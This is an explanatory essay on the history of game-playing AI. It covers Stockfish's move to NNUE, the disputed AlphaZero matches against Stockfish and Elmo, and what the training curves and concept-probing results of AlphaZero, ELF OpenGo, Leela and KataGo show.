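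A real network is likely to misjudge similar positions in the same way, so its errors are not independent and averaging helps less than this suggests. CheckersGuy wondered soon after AlphaZero's results whether its network might do even better with alpha-beta. No published match tested that combination, but Stockfish's later success shows that alpha-beta can work very well with a smaller network.

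### How NNUE made a network fast enough

NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", with the letters reversed. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Yu Nasu introduced it in 2018 for shogi programs that used alpha-beta search. It is fast because it avoids repeating calculations.

The inputs are simple facts about the position, such as "there is a white knight on f3", each of which is either 1 (true) or 0 (false). The first layer of the network has a list of weights for every input. To calculate the layer's values, h, the program adds up the lists for all the facts that are true:

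h = b + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ,

where b is a fixed starting list and each w is the list of weights for one true fact. A few small layers then turn h into a single evaluation.

When the knight moves from f3 to g5, one fact becomes false and another becomes true, but the rest stay the same. The program can therefore update the sum without starting again:

new h = h − w(knight on f3) + w(knight on g5).

Suppose the position has 30 pieces and each list contains 256 numbers. Calculating h from scratch takes 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions, whereas the update takes 2 × 256 = 512 additions and subtractions, a fifteenth as many. A capture requires subtracting one more list, because a piece disappears. The later layers must be small because the program still has to recalculate them in full. Real networks use more complicated inputs, but the saving works in the same way.

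This suits alpha-beta search, which goes from one position to the next by making a single move. It also suits an ordinary processor. A graphics processor can evaluate many positions at once, but sending it one position and waiting for the answer takes too long. A TalkChess member reported that Lai had rejected graphics processors for Giraffe for this reason.

Much of the idea was in print before AlphaZero. In 2015 Lai suggested that a cleverly designed network might let the program store and reuse intermediate results, because most positions in a search are similar. In 2016 David and colleagues sped up DeepChess by using the fact that fewer than 5% of the first layer's weights matter in any one position. They also trained a smaller network to imitate the full one, and accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 97.1%. Österlund's tests showed that a five- or six-fold speed-up would be enough. From these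 results, a reader in mid-2017 could have expected neural evaluation to overtake hand-written evaluation within a few years, even without DeepMind.

### The end of hand-written evaluation

Stockfish switched to the network gradually. *Stockfish NNUE* describes how, later in August 2020, the developers made the program a hybrid that used the network when material was fairly balanced and the hand-written function otherwise. When one side is far ahead, a quick count is good enough, and the time it saves helps more than extra accuracy would.

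By 2023 this exception mattered very little. The developers tested a version without the hand-written function in three runs of 100,000 games, and it was only about two points weaker. They removed the function, about a quarter of the program's code, although they still called it "probably the best of its class" (Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*). In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* on TalkChess, amchess called the removal a very bad idea but agreed that the old function was weaker.

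Sources disagree about when the function was removed. The Chessprogramming wiki attributes the removal to Stockfish 16, released on 30 June 2023, while the Stockfish project's documentation, quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*, dates it to August. It probably happened in early July, because Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) shows that by 13 July a programmer was already cleaning up after it. The first official release without the function was Stockfish 16.1 in 2024.

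According to the same documentation, the hand-written evaluation was about 90 points behind the network in 2020 and about 250 points behind by the end. The comparison is a little unfair, because the developers had stopped improving the hand-written one when the network arrived.

### The leading engines in 2026

In 2026 the strongest chess program is still an alpha-beta program. Stockfish 19 consistently finishes first in the main computer championships, according to its developers, and is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18. Versions 17 and 18 each gained up to 46 points over the previous version. These figures come from games between related versions, which tend to exaggerate progress, but the tournament results do not depend on such games. By version 17, Stockfish had won the main league of the Top Chess Engine Championship nine times in a row. Its opponent in most of the major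 finals of 2023 was Leela Chess Zero, an open program based on AlphaZero's method (Stockfish).

The two approaches have also partly merged. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, but its developers now train its network on hundreds of billions of positions evaluated by a Leela network, which was trained by self-play.

The premise that hand-written evaluation was too good to replace failed most clearly of the sceptics' five. Earlier learning programs did have a poor record, but that was weak evidence of what a larger effort could do, as kbhearn had recognised. Slow evaluation was a serious handicap in 2017, but programmers reduced it within three years. Those who ruled out Monte Carlo tree search were wrong, because it works in chess with a strong enough network, although it has not replaced alpha-beta in the top engines. The belief that searching faster and deeper improves chess play has held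 up best, and it is probably why many programmers were so confident about the other four premises.

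## Checking what AlphaZero's wins over Stockfish and Elmo measured

AlphaZero's match against Stockfish in December 2017 was the first strong evidence that the chess programmers' doubts were mistaken. Within days, critics complained that DeepMind had handicapped Stockfish and that "four hours" of learning was misleading. A year later, DeepMind published a longer match under better conditions. Scoring a forecast against these results requires knowing how much of the original claim held up.

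### One algorithm for three games

AlphaZero is essentially AlphaGo Zero without the parts that only worked in Go. DeepMind's Go matches had no draws, so AlphaGo Zero only had to estimate its chance of winning. Chess games are often drawn, so AlphaZero estimates the expected result, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. For example, one move might win 30% of the time, draw 60% and lose 10%, for an expected result of 0.2, while another wins 45%, draws 10% and loses 45%, for an expected result of 0. A program that only maximised its chance of winning would choose the second move, but AlphaZero chooses the first.

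AlphaGo Zero also turned each Go position into eight training examples by rotating and reflecting it. This doesn't work in chess, because pawns move in only one direction and castling differs between the two sides of the board. AlphaZero doesn't use these extra examples, even in Go. DeepMind also dropped the 400-game test that each new network had to pass before it could generate training games. AlphaZero continually updates a single network and always uses the latest version to generate games.

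Silver and colleagues used the same network design and nearly the same settings for all three games. They changed only the amount of random noise in the search, which depended on the typical number of legal moves, and the schedule for reducing the size of the network's updates during training.

Chess and shogi suited this convolutional design less well than Go did, because their rules are less local and less uniform. A chess queen can cross the board in one move, and a pawn can advance two squares only from its starting row. The researchers encoded a chess move as a starting square and one of 73 kinds of move, such as "three squares diagonally forward to the left". That gives 64 × 73 = 4,672 combinations, nearly all illegal in any one position. A plain list of moves worked almost as well, so this encoding probably didn't supply hidden chess knowledge.

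DeepMind used one algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game from random weights. No single program could play all three, and the chess network learned nothing from Go.

### What "four hours" took

Each training run had 700,000 steps, and each step used 4,096 positions to adjust the network. To find out when AlphaZero overtook the older programs, DeepMind tested versions from different stages of training in rating games at one second a move. The chip-hours below are the hours multiplied by 5,000, the number of first-generation TPUs that generated the training games.

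| Game and paper | Program overtaken | Training steps | Hours | Chip-hours | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 2017 and 2018 | Stockfish | 300,000 | 4 | 20,000 | 2.3 years |
| Shogi, 2017 and 2018 | Elmo | 110,000 | about 2 | 10,000 | 1.1 years |
| Go, 2017 | AlphaGo Lee | 165,000 | 8 | 40,000 | 4.6 years |
| Go, 2018 | AlphaGo Lee | 74,000 | 30 | 150,000 | 17 years |

The 2017 paper gives slightly less than two hours for shogi. The Go figures changed much more between the papers. The 2017 paper reports that AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee after eight hours. In the run reported in the later paper, this took nearly four times as many hours but fewer than half as many steps, and the full run took 13 days instead of 34 hours.

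The table leaves out the second-generation TPUs that trained the networks, 64 in the first paper and 16 in the second. They add about 1% to the number of chip-hours. If AlphaZero generated games at a steady rate, it played about 19 million, or 1,300 a second, before it overtook Stockfish.

Silver and colleagues say a first-generation TPU runs a trained network about as fast as a Titan V, a graphics card that people could buy. Albert Silver (not the David Silver who led the AlphaZero work) wrote in *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* (2018), for the chess news site ChessBase, that this card performed almost identically to one costing $1,200. At that price, 5,000 cards would cost $6 million. A single card would need more than two years to generate the same games. The four hours therefore depended on how many chips DeepMind could use at once. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers,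 called the figure "highly misleading" for this reason in a statement that Doggers printed in *AlphaZero Chess*.

Journalists also confused the rating games with the match. Doggers wrote that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish 64–36 after four hours of training, and *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* (Klein, 2017) gave the same impression. But after four hours AlphaZero had only just overtaken Stockfish in the rating games, which were played at one second a move. The version that won the match had trained for nine hours, or 45,000 chip-hours.

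The one-second games may have made AlphaZero look slower to learn than it was. In DeepMind's first tests, it gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time, so it might have overtaken Stockfish earlier in training if both had had more time per move. The 2018 paper reports that independent training runs gave similar results, so the four-hour figure did not come from one unusually fast run. But the four-hour figure leaves out the years of work on AlphaGo that produced the method.

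### The two chess matches

DeepMind ran the second match in early 2018 but published the result only in December, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018). The table's settings come from the two papers and the Chessprogramming wiki's summary of the second paper's supplement.

| | Published in 2017 | Published in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move |
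| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash memory | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's chips | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Lead in Elo points | 100 | 52 |
| 95% range for the lead | 68 to 134 | 44 to 60 |

The Elo figures come from the usual formula, which gives 400 × log₁₀(0.64 / 0.36) ≈ 100 points for the first match and 400 × log₁₀(0.5745 / 0.4255) ≈ 52 points for the second. Albert Silver gave the lead in the second match as 104 points, about twice the figure calculated from the score.

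AlphaZero's Elo lead fell by about half, but unfair conditions in the first match did not necessarily cause the whole drop. The version of AlphaZero that played the second match may not have been identical to the first. Draws also limit how large an Elo lead can get, as Silver and colleagues point out. AlphaZero won 26 games for every one it lost in the second match, yet its lead was only 52 points, and turning all six losses into draws would have raised it only to 54.

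Shogi has few draws, and AlphaZero's result against Elmo hardly changed between 2017 and 2018. In 2017 it won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8, a score of 91%, which implies a lead of 402 Elo points. In 2018 it won 91.2% of its games, which implies a lead of at least 406. Elmo had also played the first match with 1 GB of hash memory and one minute a move, but those conditions do not explain its defeat, because the 2018 result was nearly the same. AlphaZero also beat Elmo at the faster time limits of the 2017 shogi championship and defeated a second strong program, both by wide margins.

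### The complaints about Stockfish's settings

According to chess24, critics were implying that Stockfish might have won under fair conditions. Their main complaint was that it had too little memory. A chess program can reach the same position through different orders of moves, so it stores positions it has already searched in a hash table to avoid searching them again. During the 2017 match, Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second, or 4.2 billion a minute. At ten bytes per position, its 1 GB hash table could hold only about 100 million.

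In *Alpha Zero*, a thread on the OpenChess forum, a programmer who calls himself BB+ said that giving Stockfish a 1 GB hash table showed "cluelessness about computer chess". H.G. Muller, another programmer, called hash size "a pathetic excuse". He estimated that doubling an overloaded table gains only 5 to 8 Elo points, and that a program never needs many of the positions it searches again. Mark Lefler thought the small table had weakened Stockfish by about 50 Elo points.

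Kai Laskos tested this in January 2018 and discussed the results in the TalkChess thread *SF was more seriously handicapped than I thought*. He gave one copy of Stockfish 128 MB of memory and another 1 MB, which he considered as severe a shortage as Stockfish had in DeepMind's match. The copy with more memory won 189 games, lost 66 and drew 745, a lead of 43 Elo points. That is about 6 points for each of the seven doublings from 1 MB to 128 MB, within Muller's range. The programmers' actual disagreement was about how many doublings Stockfish had needed, and Muller had at first allowed for only one and a half.

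Laskos expected a smaller effect in the actual match, because extra memory helps less in slower games on faster machines. Rasmus Althoff objected that a test between two copies of Stockfish could not show how a better-equipped Stockfish would do against AlphaZero. He thought the better-equipped Stockfish would just have examined its losing moves "a bit deeper".

Romstad objected first to the fixed limit of one minute per move. Stockfish's programmers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical moments and spend longer on them, which a fixed time made useless. He also said nobody had properly tested Stockfish with 64 threads. For the second match, DeepMind copied the time limits and processor settings of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship final, which Stockfish had won. According to Chess for All Ages (2019), a blog that reprints part of the supplement, most of the other matches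 used the same time limits. Stockfish could now manage its own time, while AlphaZero used a twentieth of its remaining time on each move.

Some critics also complained that DeepMind had used Stockfish 8, which was a year old. Lefler thought the newest development version was about 40 points stronger. Muller replied that DeepMind had sensibly chosen the latest official release. In 2018 DeepMind also tested AlphaZero against a development version from 13 January, and Pete reports almost the same result as against Stockfish 8.

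Stockfish had improved by the time the full paper came out. In the TalkChess thread *Alphazero news* (2018), Laskos reported that Stockfish 10 beat Stockfish 8 by 22 wins to 5, with 73 draws, a lead of about 60 rating points. He guessed that Stockfish 10 and AlphaZero would be closely matched if they started from the championship's opening positions. DeepMind never published such a match. The claim that AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish therefore holds only for particular versions, and it may already have been out of date by then.

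### The opening book

The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the first match "dishonest" because Stockfish had played without an opening book, a collection of prepared moves for the start of a game. He expected AlphaZero to win even if Stockfish had a book, but by a smaller margin. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the rival program Komodo, argued that AlphaZero had in effect built its own book during training. Muller disagreed, saying that AlphaZero had learned to play chess well in general and used that knowledge to find its opening moves during the game.

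The first paper included matches from the twelve most popular human openings, and AlphaZero won every match overall. BB+ suspected a bias because AlphaZero had often played these openings in training, and he wanted DeepMind to use an independent collection of openings. Matthew Lai, the Giraffe programmer who had joined DeepMind, replied in *Alphazero news* that nobody had hand-picked the openings. He said that if they favoured AlphaZero, that only showed it played common human openings better.

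DeepMind's later tests gave Stockfish a strong opening book. AlphaZero still won overall, but Stockfish now won a substantial number of games when AlphaZero played black. This was partly because AlphaZero had to vary its opening moves to avoid repeating the same game, which led it to choose some slightly worse moves.

The closest result came from the opening positions of the 2016 championship final. Silver and colleagues write that AlphaZero "won convincingly" there too. A TalkChess member gave the score in *Alphazero news* as 17 wins, 75 draws and 8 losses, a lead of 31 Elo points. If the programs had been equally strong, AlphaZero would have won at least 17 of the 25 decisive games about 5% of the time, so this match alone is fairly weak evidence that AlphaZero was stronger. Silver and colleagues explain that both programs lost more often because many of these openings favour one side.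 Stockfish won one game in 22 moves.

Laskos had also tried to measure the combined effect of the book and the other aids. As a stand-in for AlphaZero, he used a copy of Stockfish with four times as much thinking time as its opponent, another copy of Stockfish. It won 19 games, lost 1 and drew 20. He then gave the copy with less time a book, normal time management and endgame tables, which list the correct result for positions with few pieces. The copy with more time won 3 games, lost 2 and drew 35, and its lead fell from about 170 Elo points to about 10. Each match had only 40 games, and Laskos warned that the book was particularly good against Stockfish. But the test suggests that the missing aids mattered more than the small hash table.

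### How unequal was the hardware?

Nakamura said AlphaZero was "basically using the Google super computer" while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop. He confused the hardware used for training with the hardware used for playing. DeepMind trained AlphaZero on thousands of chips, but AlphaZero played on one machine with four TPUs. Stockfish ran on 64 threads, far more than a laptop had.

BB+ and Muller still disagreed about how to compare the two machines. BB+ estimated that AlphaZero's chips could do at least 100 times as many arithmetic operations a second as Stockfish's machine, which he thought was worth 200 Elo points or more. Muller answered that each TPU was a single chip that did a great many multiplications, and that Stockfish would run far more slowly on it, if at all. But BB+ also calculated that four TPUs used about 300 watts, probably about as much power as Stockfish's machine.

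In the second match, both sides nominally had 44 processor cores, but Lai said in *Alphazero news* that most of AlphaZero's were idle. He joked that Stockfish also "got 4 TPUs", since they were in the same machine, but Stockfish couldn't use them.

DeepMind's matches with unequal thinking time are a better test of the hardware objection. AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the time, and Pete reports that Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth. Giving a program a tenth of the time reduces its computation about as much as running it on a machine a tenth as fast. So if AlphaZero's hardware was ten times as powerful as Stockfish's, AlphaZero would still have won on equal hardware, but if it was 100 times as powerful, as BB+ estimated, Stockfish would have won.

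In shogi, AlphaZero won 46% of its games against Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's time, so a hundredfold adjustment would have left the two programs roughly level.

### Which claims survived

Lefler first estimated that Stockfish would have gained 40 points from using the newer version and 50 from a larger hash table. If he was right, AlphaZero's lead in 2017 would fall from 100 points to 10, and an opening book could have removed the rest. On those estimates, a forecast that a self-taught program would reach Stockfish's level by the end of 2017 came true, but a forecast that it would clearly be stronger was still in doubt. Muller thought only reaching that level mattered scientifically, and BB+ largely agreed that the interesting result was that AlphaZero came close to the best programs at all.

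The second match settled most of the remaining doubt about Stockfish 8 and tested some of the critics' predictions. Romstad had expected many more draws under normal conditions, and the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%. Nakamura had correctly expected AlphaZero to win by less. Muller had thought DeepMind was unlikely to hold a fairer rematch, but it had begun one within weeks.

Outsiders could not repeat the matches, because DeepMind did not release AlphaZero. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) complained about this and noted that all ten games in the first paper were wins for AlphaZero. DeepMind later released 210 chess games, including losses, and 100 shogi games, along with a detailed outline of the code. Lai explained in *Alphazero news* that the program was hard to release because it depended so closely on Google's systems, and that the ideas mattered more than the code. But DeepMind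 did not publish the games in which Stockfish used an opening book, which some programmers had most wanted to see.

### How players and programmers reacted

Most of the grandmasters whom Doggers quoted were astonished by the first match. Fabiano Caruana had never seen another program dominate like that, and Wesley So guessed that AlphaZero's rating might be between 3,700 and 4,000. Stockfish's rating was somewhat over 3,400, so a 100-point lead would put AlphaZero somewhat over 3,500, well below So's guess. Levon Aronian was excited but unsure about the match conditions.

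Maxime Vachier-Lagrave noticed that Stockfish often evaluated its position as fine for about twenty moves before its evaluation showed that it was losing. This supports Althoff's point that more speed alone might not have saved it. It also explains why many players cared more about the games than the score. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who studied thousands of AlphaZero's games, said it gave up pieces early for advantages that appeared only much later. DeepMind had given Sadler special access and quoted him in its announcement, but others could check his description against the published games.

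The shogi games looked even stranger. Yoshiharu Habu, the only player to have held all seven major shogi titles, said some of AlphaZero's moves went against shogi theory. The program moved its king to the centre of the board, which would look dangerous to a human, yet it stayed in control. A shogi enthusiast quoted by Albert Silver found the games "utterly impenetrable".

Several people said they had half expected the result. Kaufman told Klein that he had been "rather expecting something like this" since AlphaGo Zero. Kasparov thought people should have expected it after AlphaGo, but he also said they had usually assumed that no machine could play this well from scratch, because chess needed "too much empirical knowledge". Kasparov's second remark is probably the better guide to what chess experts believed beforehand. Kaufman's is harder to judge because he made it after he knew the result.

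Romstad thought an AlphaZero-like program might run on ordinary computers within a few years. But he thought training one would cost far more than hobbyists could afford, unless many volunteers shared their computers in an open project. By the time DeepMind published the second match, one such project, Leela Chess Zero, was already competing against the leading chess programs.

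## Reading the training curves of DeepMind's programs and their open replications

The matches against Stockfish and Elmo measured AlphaZero's strength at the end of its training. DeepMind's papers also include training curves, which plot a program's Elo rating against training time, and other groups have since repeated the experiment and published their own curves. Early in a run, someone might hope to predict from the curve whether progress will continue smoothly, where the program will level off, and when it will pass a particular rival. These are separate questions, because a perfectly smooth curve can still be of little help in predicting where the program will level off or when it will pass a rival.

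### Where DeepMind's curves bend

Silver and colleagues used games at one second a move to rate AlphaZero throughout its 700,000 training steps. The step at which it passed an older program and its match results once fully trained, both published, give a rough idea of how fast it was still improving late in the run.

| Game | Older program and step at which AlphaZero passed it | Lead at the end | Average gain per 100,000 steps in between |
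|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, 300,000 | 100 | 25 |
| Shogi | Elmo, 110,000 | 402 | 68 |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee, 165,000 | about 680 or more | about 125 or more |

The Go row combines two matches. AlphaZero beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40, a lead of 70 Elo points. That version had beaten AlphaGo Lee 100–0, which puts it at least 600 points above AlphaGo Lee.

Before it caught up with Stockfish, AlphaZero must have improved much faster than it did afterward, because a program that plays random moves is thousands of points weaker than Stockfish. Even if AlphaZero started only 3,000 points behind, it gained an average of 1,000 points per 100,000 steps until it caught up, 40 times its later pace. The slowdown may have been even sharper, because the 100-point lead comes from games played at a minute a move, and extra thinking time helped AlphaZero more than Stockfish.

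AlphaZero was probably still improving when its Go training run ended. Silver and colleagues point out that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero had trained about 100 times as long as AlphaZero needed to pass AlphaGo Lee, and that they did not train AlphaZero for that long.

Extending such a curve in a straight line greatly overestimates the program's final strength. AlphaGo Zero matched AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and was at least 600 Elo points ahead after 72, a gain of about 17 points an hour. At that rate, it would have been more than 15,000 points ahead after 40 days. The version trained for 40 days was 1,446 points ahead, even though its network was twice as deep.

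Forecasts that allow for the bend in the curve can still differ widely. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero on chess again, this time for a million steps, and played its checkpoints (saved versions of the network) against each other. Averaged over two sets of openings, the program gained about 354 points between steps 32,000 and 64,000, and about 138 between 64,000 and 128,000. A forecaster with only these two numbers could assume that each doubling of training brings 39% of the previous gain, as the second did, and predict that the remaining three doublings would add about 80 points. The forecaster could also assume that each later doubling brings another 138 points, and predict a gain of about 410. Both assumptions fit the two numbers, but the predictions differ by more than 300 points at the end of the run.

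Forecasters can predict when a program will pass a rival only where its training curve is steep. AlphaGo Zero improved by 17 Elo points an hour, so misjudging the gap by 50 points would shift the predicted time by three hours, or 4% of the three-day run. Late in AlphaZero's chess training, progress was so slow that the same error would shift the prediction by 200,000 steps, or 29% of the run. AlphaZero passed Stockfish 8 at step 300,000. At its late pace, it would have passed Stockfish 10, which was about 60 points stronger, at roughly step 540,000. It would never have passed a rival 110 points stronger than Stockfish 8 during the run.

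### How a smooth rise becomes a sudden win

People usually learn about these programs from match results, which change much more abruptly than ratings. Suppose a program gains 20 rating points every hour and keeps playing the same opponent, who does not improve.

| Hour | Rating compared with the opponent's | Expected score per game | Chance of winning at least three games out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
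| 0 | −400 | 9% | 1% |
| 10 | −200 | 24% | 9% |
| 15 | −100 | 36% | 25% |
| 20 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 25 | +100 | 64% | 75% |
| 30 | +200 | 76% | 91% |
| 40 | +400 | 91% | 99% |

Between hours 10 and 30, the program's expected score rises from 24% to 76%, and its chance of winning a five-game match rises from 9% to 91%. The program improves just as fast before and after this period, but its results hardly change. An observer who saw only the matches would think the program had learned to play in under a day.

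This explains why a champion's defeat can look sudden even when progress was steady, but not AlphaGo's lead of about 1,200 points over Crazy Stone, which was a jump in the rating itself.

A match against a much stronger opponent shows only that the gap is large, as AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win did. An early estimate of the gap's size requires opponents of intermediate strength. The groups that later copied AlphaZero used earlier versions of their own program, a series of networks from another project, or Stockfish with a strict limit on how many positions it could search.

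### When AlphaZero learned chess concepts

A player's overall rating can rise smoothly while the skills behind it appear quite suddenly. To find out what AlphaZero's network learned and when, McGrath and colleagues took concepts that chess programmers had written down, such as king safety, mobility and the threat of checkmate. Many came from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function. They tried to predict each concept's value from a simple weighted sum of the numbers inside AlphaZero's network. If the sum predicts the value well on positions not used to fit it, the network contains the information in an easily readable form.

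They repeated this at each layer of the network and at many checkpoints. The positions always came from the same collection of human games, so a change in accuracy had to come from the network.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | The network learned that material matters, and its evaluations came to depend mainly on it |
| From about 32,000 | Many other concepts became readable, and king safety, threats and mobility began to affect the evaluation |
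| 25,000–60,000 | Standard openings appeared |
| By about 128,000 | The values of the pieces were close to those in chess books |
| Up to 1,000,000 | The openings became more refined |

Much of this happened in the first 6% of the run. At the pace of the 2017 chess run, 32,000 steps would have taken less than half an hour. Some changes were faster. The network adopted 1. e4, the most popular first move in chess history, within about 10,000 steps. At first it gave Black's four most common replies to 1. e4 a combined probability of 20%, as if all 20 legal moves were equally likely, but this soon rose to 80%.

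Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied games between checkpoints before he saw these measurements. He thought the 16,000-step version valued the pieces only crudely, while the 32,000-step version valued them well. In his view, the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety, and by 128,000 the program was much better at judging which attacks would succeed. His account agrees well with the order in the table and is fairly independent evidence, since he worked from the moves alone.

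The timing was also repeatable, as a second training run gave very similar results, but the program's preferences varied more between runs. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs ended up giving the Berlin Defence about 90% of the probability, and the other two gave nearly as much to a different reply. Kramnik considers the two replies about equally good, so chance may largely determine which one a run settles on. A forecaster with one finished run could therefore have predicted roughly when the next would learn openings, but not which ones it would choose.

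A weighted sum that predicts king safety may be detecting something that is only correlated with it. Prediction accuracy can also fall as the program gets stronger. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's measure of material imbalance became harder to predict from the later layers. The network may have used the information in earlier layers and then discarded it, or stored it in a more complicated form, so a falling curve is weak evidence that the program has lost the concept.

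### Ladders

AlphaZero learned the basics of chess in roughly the order a person would, but Go programs trained by self-play learned the basics of Go in a different order. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in its training, although beginners understand them after a few examples because each move is forced. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a stone, the other extends to escape, and the first immediately threatens again. The stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge, where the escaping player loses them, or meet a friendly stone that saves them.

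Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) tested ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open version of AlphaZero for Go, on 100 ladder positions throughout training. Its error rate generally fell while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) stayed the same, rose when the researchers reduced the learning rate, and then fell again. Searching 6,400 positions a move instead of 1,600 helped, but the program still made mistakes late in training, when it was far stronger than any beginner.

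Tian and colleagues suspect that the network's design makes ladders hard to learn. A convolutional layer combines information only from neighbouring points, but the result of a ladder may depend on a single stone on the far side of the board. With 3 × 3 filters, information about a stone 15 lines away must pass through 15 layers. The network is deep enough for that, but learning a general rule this way seems difficult, and the researchers think the network memorises particular cases instead.

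A program can have a high overall rating and still lack an elementary skill. In some of the games against professionals, ELF OpenGo's estimate of its chances of winning dropped sharply, and the researchers mention ladders as one of the weaknesses behind this. It still won those games, because the professionals could not keep their advantage.

### ELF OpenGo

The main run used 2,000 GPUs to play 20 million games in 16 days. Like AlphaGo Zero, the program searched 1,600 positions for each move. Tian and colleagues judged that the program passed human level after nine days.

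ELF OpenGo's best-known results belong to an earlier prototype. In 2018 the prototype beat four of the world's top 30 players by a combined 20–0, using 50 seconds a move while the humans had unlimited time. By the calculation used for AlphaGo Zero's 100–0, it was at least 320 Elo points stronger than they were. It also beat Leela Zero, then the strongest open Go program, 980–18, which implies a lead of about 700 points. But the researchers changed the code while the prototype was training, so nobody can repeat that run. The documented program matched the prototype after about a million training steps and was winning 60% of games against it when training ended at 1.5 million.

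Progress was much less smooth than DeepMind's results might suggest. The program's strength varied a lot from one checkpoint to the next, and reducing the learning rate did not help. This makes it hard to say exactly how strong the program became. The researchers put the version they released, from step 1.29 million, about 150 Elo points above the prototype. For comparison, a 60% score corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. A version chosen because it did well in tests is likely to be a little weaker than those tests suggest.

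The usual way of drawing the curve hid some of the setbacks. Tian and colleagues first rated each checkpoint only against the one before it and added up the differences. Suppose version B wins 60% of its games against A, and C wins 60% against B. This method puts C 140 points above A, even if C would lose a match to A because it no longer handles an opening that A often plays. When the researchers rated every checkpoint against a mixture of the others, the program clearly got worse between steps 300,000 and 400,000, where the first method had shown an almost steady rise. The first method also inflated the ratings when it compared checkpoints more often. Comparing them every 25,000 steps gave a higher curve than comparing them every 50,000, for the same program.

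The network's accuracy at predicting professionals' moves would also have misled a forecaster who used it to measure the program's skill. It levelled off at about 46% after 125,000 steps, 8% of the way through the 16-day run. Facebook AI (2019) stresses that the program kept getting stronger long after that.

The program did plateau at the end. When the researchers continued to two million steps with a tenth of the learning rate, it hardly improved and became less stable. They suspect the games had become too similar for it to learn anything new.

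### Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero

Leela Zero and its chess counterpart, Leela Chess Zero, relied on volunteers. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the projects as, in part, a community effort to compute the trained networks, which DeepMind had not released.

Leela Zero's training took years, and most of what is known about its efficiency comes from a competitor's paper, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which reports that bugs slowed roughly the first 10–15% of the run. The project later enlarged its network in stages, up to twice the depth of ELF OpenGo's. At times it also trained on games generated by ELF OpenGo's stronger networks, which probably sped it up. In April 2018 it was about 700 points behind ELF's prototype, but its last networks were well above ELF's final one. Because the algorithm, the network and the data all changed during the run, Leela Zero's curve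 is poor evidence of how fast one unchanged algorithm improves, though it is good evidence that volunteers could eventually match a large company.

Leela Chess Zero's tournament results, such as its 2023 finals against Stockfish, are hard to convert into a training curve because the other programs were improving too. The project also moved away from AlphaZero's original design. Wu cites it as an example of a program whose network included newer components for using information from the whole board.

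### KataGo

Wu built KataGo to find out how much of the computing was necessary. Like AlphaZero, it started from random play. It passed ELF OpenGo's final version after 19 days and 4.2 million games, using at most 28 GPUs. Wu estimates that this took 1.4 GPU-years, and that ELF OpenGo took 74 on the same kind of chip, about 50 times as much. In a 400-game match with equal numbers of trials per move, KataGo won 239 games, a lead of 69 Elo points with a margin of error of 36. Its lead was slightly larger in two matches with equal time.

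To find out which techniques reduced the training KataGo needed, Wu did shorter training runs with one technique removed from each and measured how much more training they took to reach the same strength.

| Technique removed | Training needed compared with full KataGo |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | 1.65 times |
| Layers that combine information from the whole board | 1.60 times |
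| Go-specific inputs, including ladders, and shortcuts for ending games | 1.55 times |
| Playing most moves with a fast search and some with a full one | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Forcing the search to try neglected moves, then leaving the wasted trials out of the training data | 1.25 times |

The first technique works because the result of a game gives very little information about what went wrong. A player may misjudge one corner and lose the game 200 moves later. If the network also has to predict who will own each point, the error appears in its predictions for that corner, and training can correct it there.

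These factors multiply to about 9, which leaves a factor of five or six unexplained. Wu suspects that 9 is too low, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the tests ended after about two days. Differences in software may account for some of the rest. The claimed 50-fold saving is well supported as a comparison between two finished programs, but less well supported as a measure of what the six ideas contributed.

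The tests also show that the early part of a training curve can be a poor guide to a method's value. The whole-board layers, the forced trials and the prediction of replies made little difference at first but a clear difference later. A researcher who compared two versions for only a few hours might have discarded ideas that would have saved weeks.

KataGo's schedule of network sizes also affected the shape of its curve. Wu started with a small, fast network and switched to larger ones after about 0.75, 1.75 and 7.5 days. In one of the test runs, strength jumped when the network grew. Wu thinks the small network had fitted its limited early data too closely and never fully recovered. The schedule determined when the jump happened, though on a graph it would look like a sudden discovery.

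KataGo later became much stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that a later KataGo network played like a weak professional without search, at about 2,740 on the goratings.org scale. With 512 trials a move, the estimate rises to 4,500, over 600 points above the best human. The higher estimate includes gains measured in games between KataGo networks, so it may be too high for the same reason as the 4,500 that DeepMind once gave AlphaGo Lee.

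### A chess run on one machine

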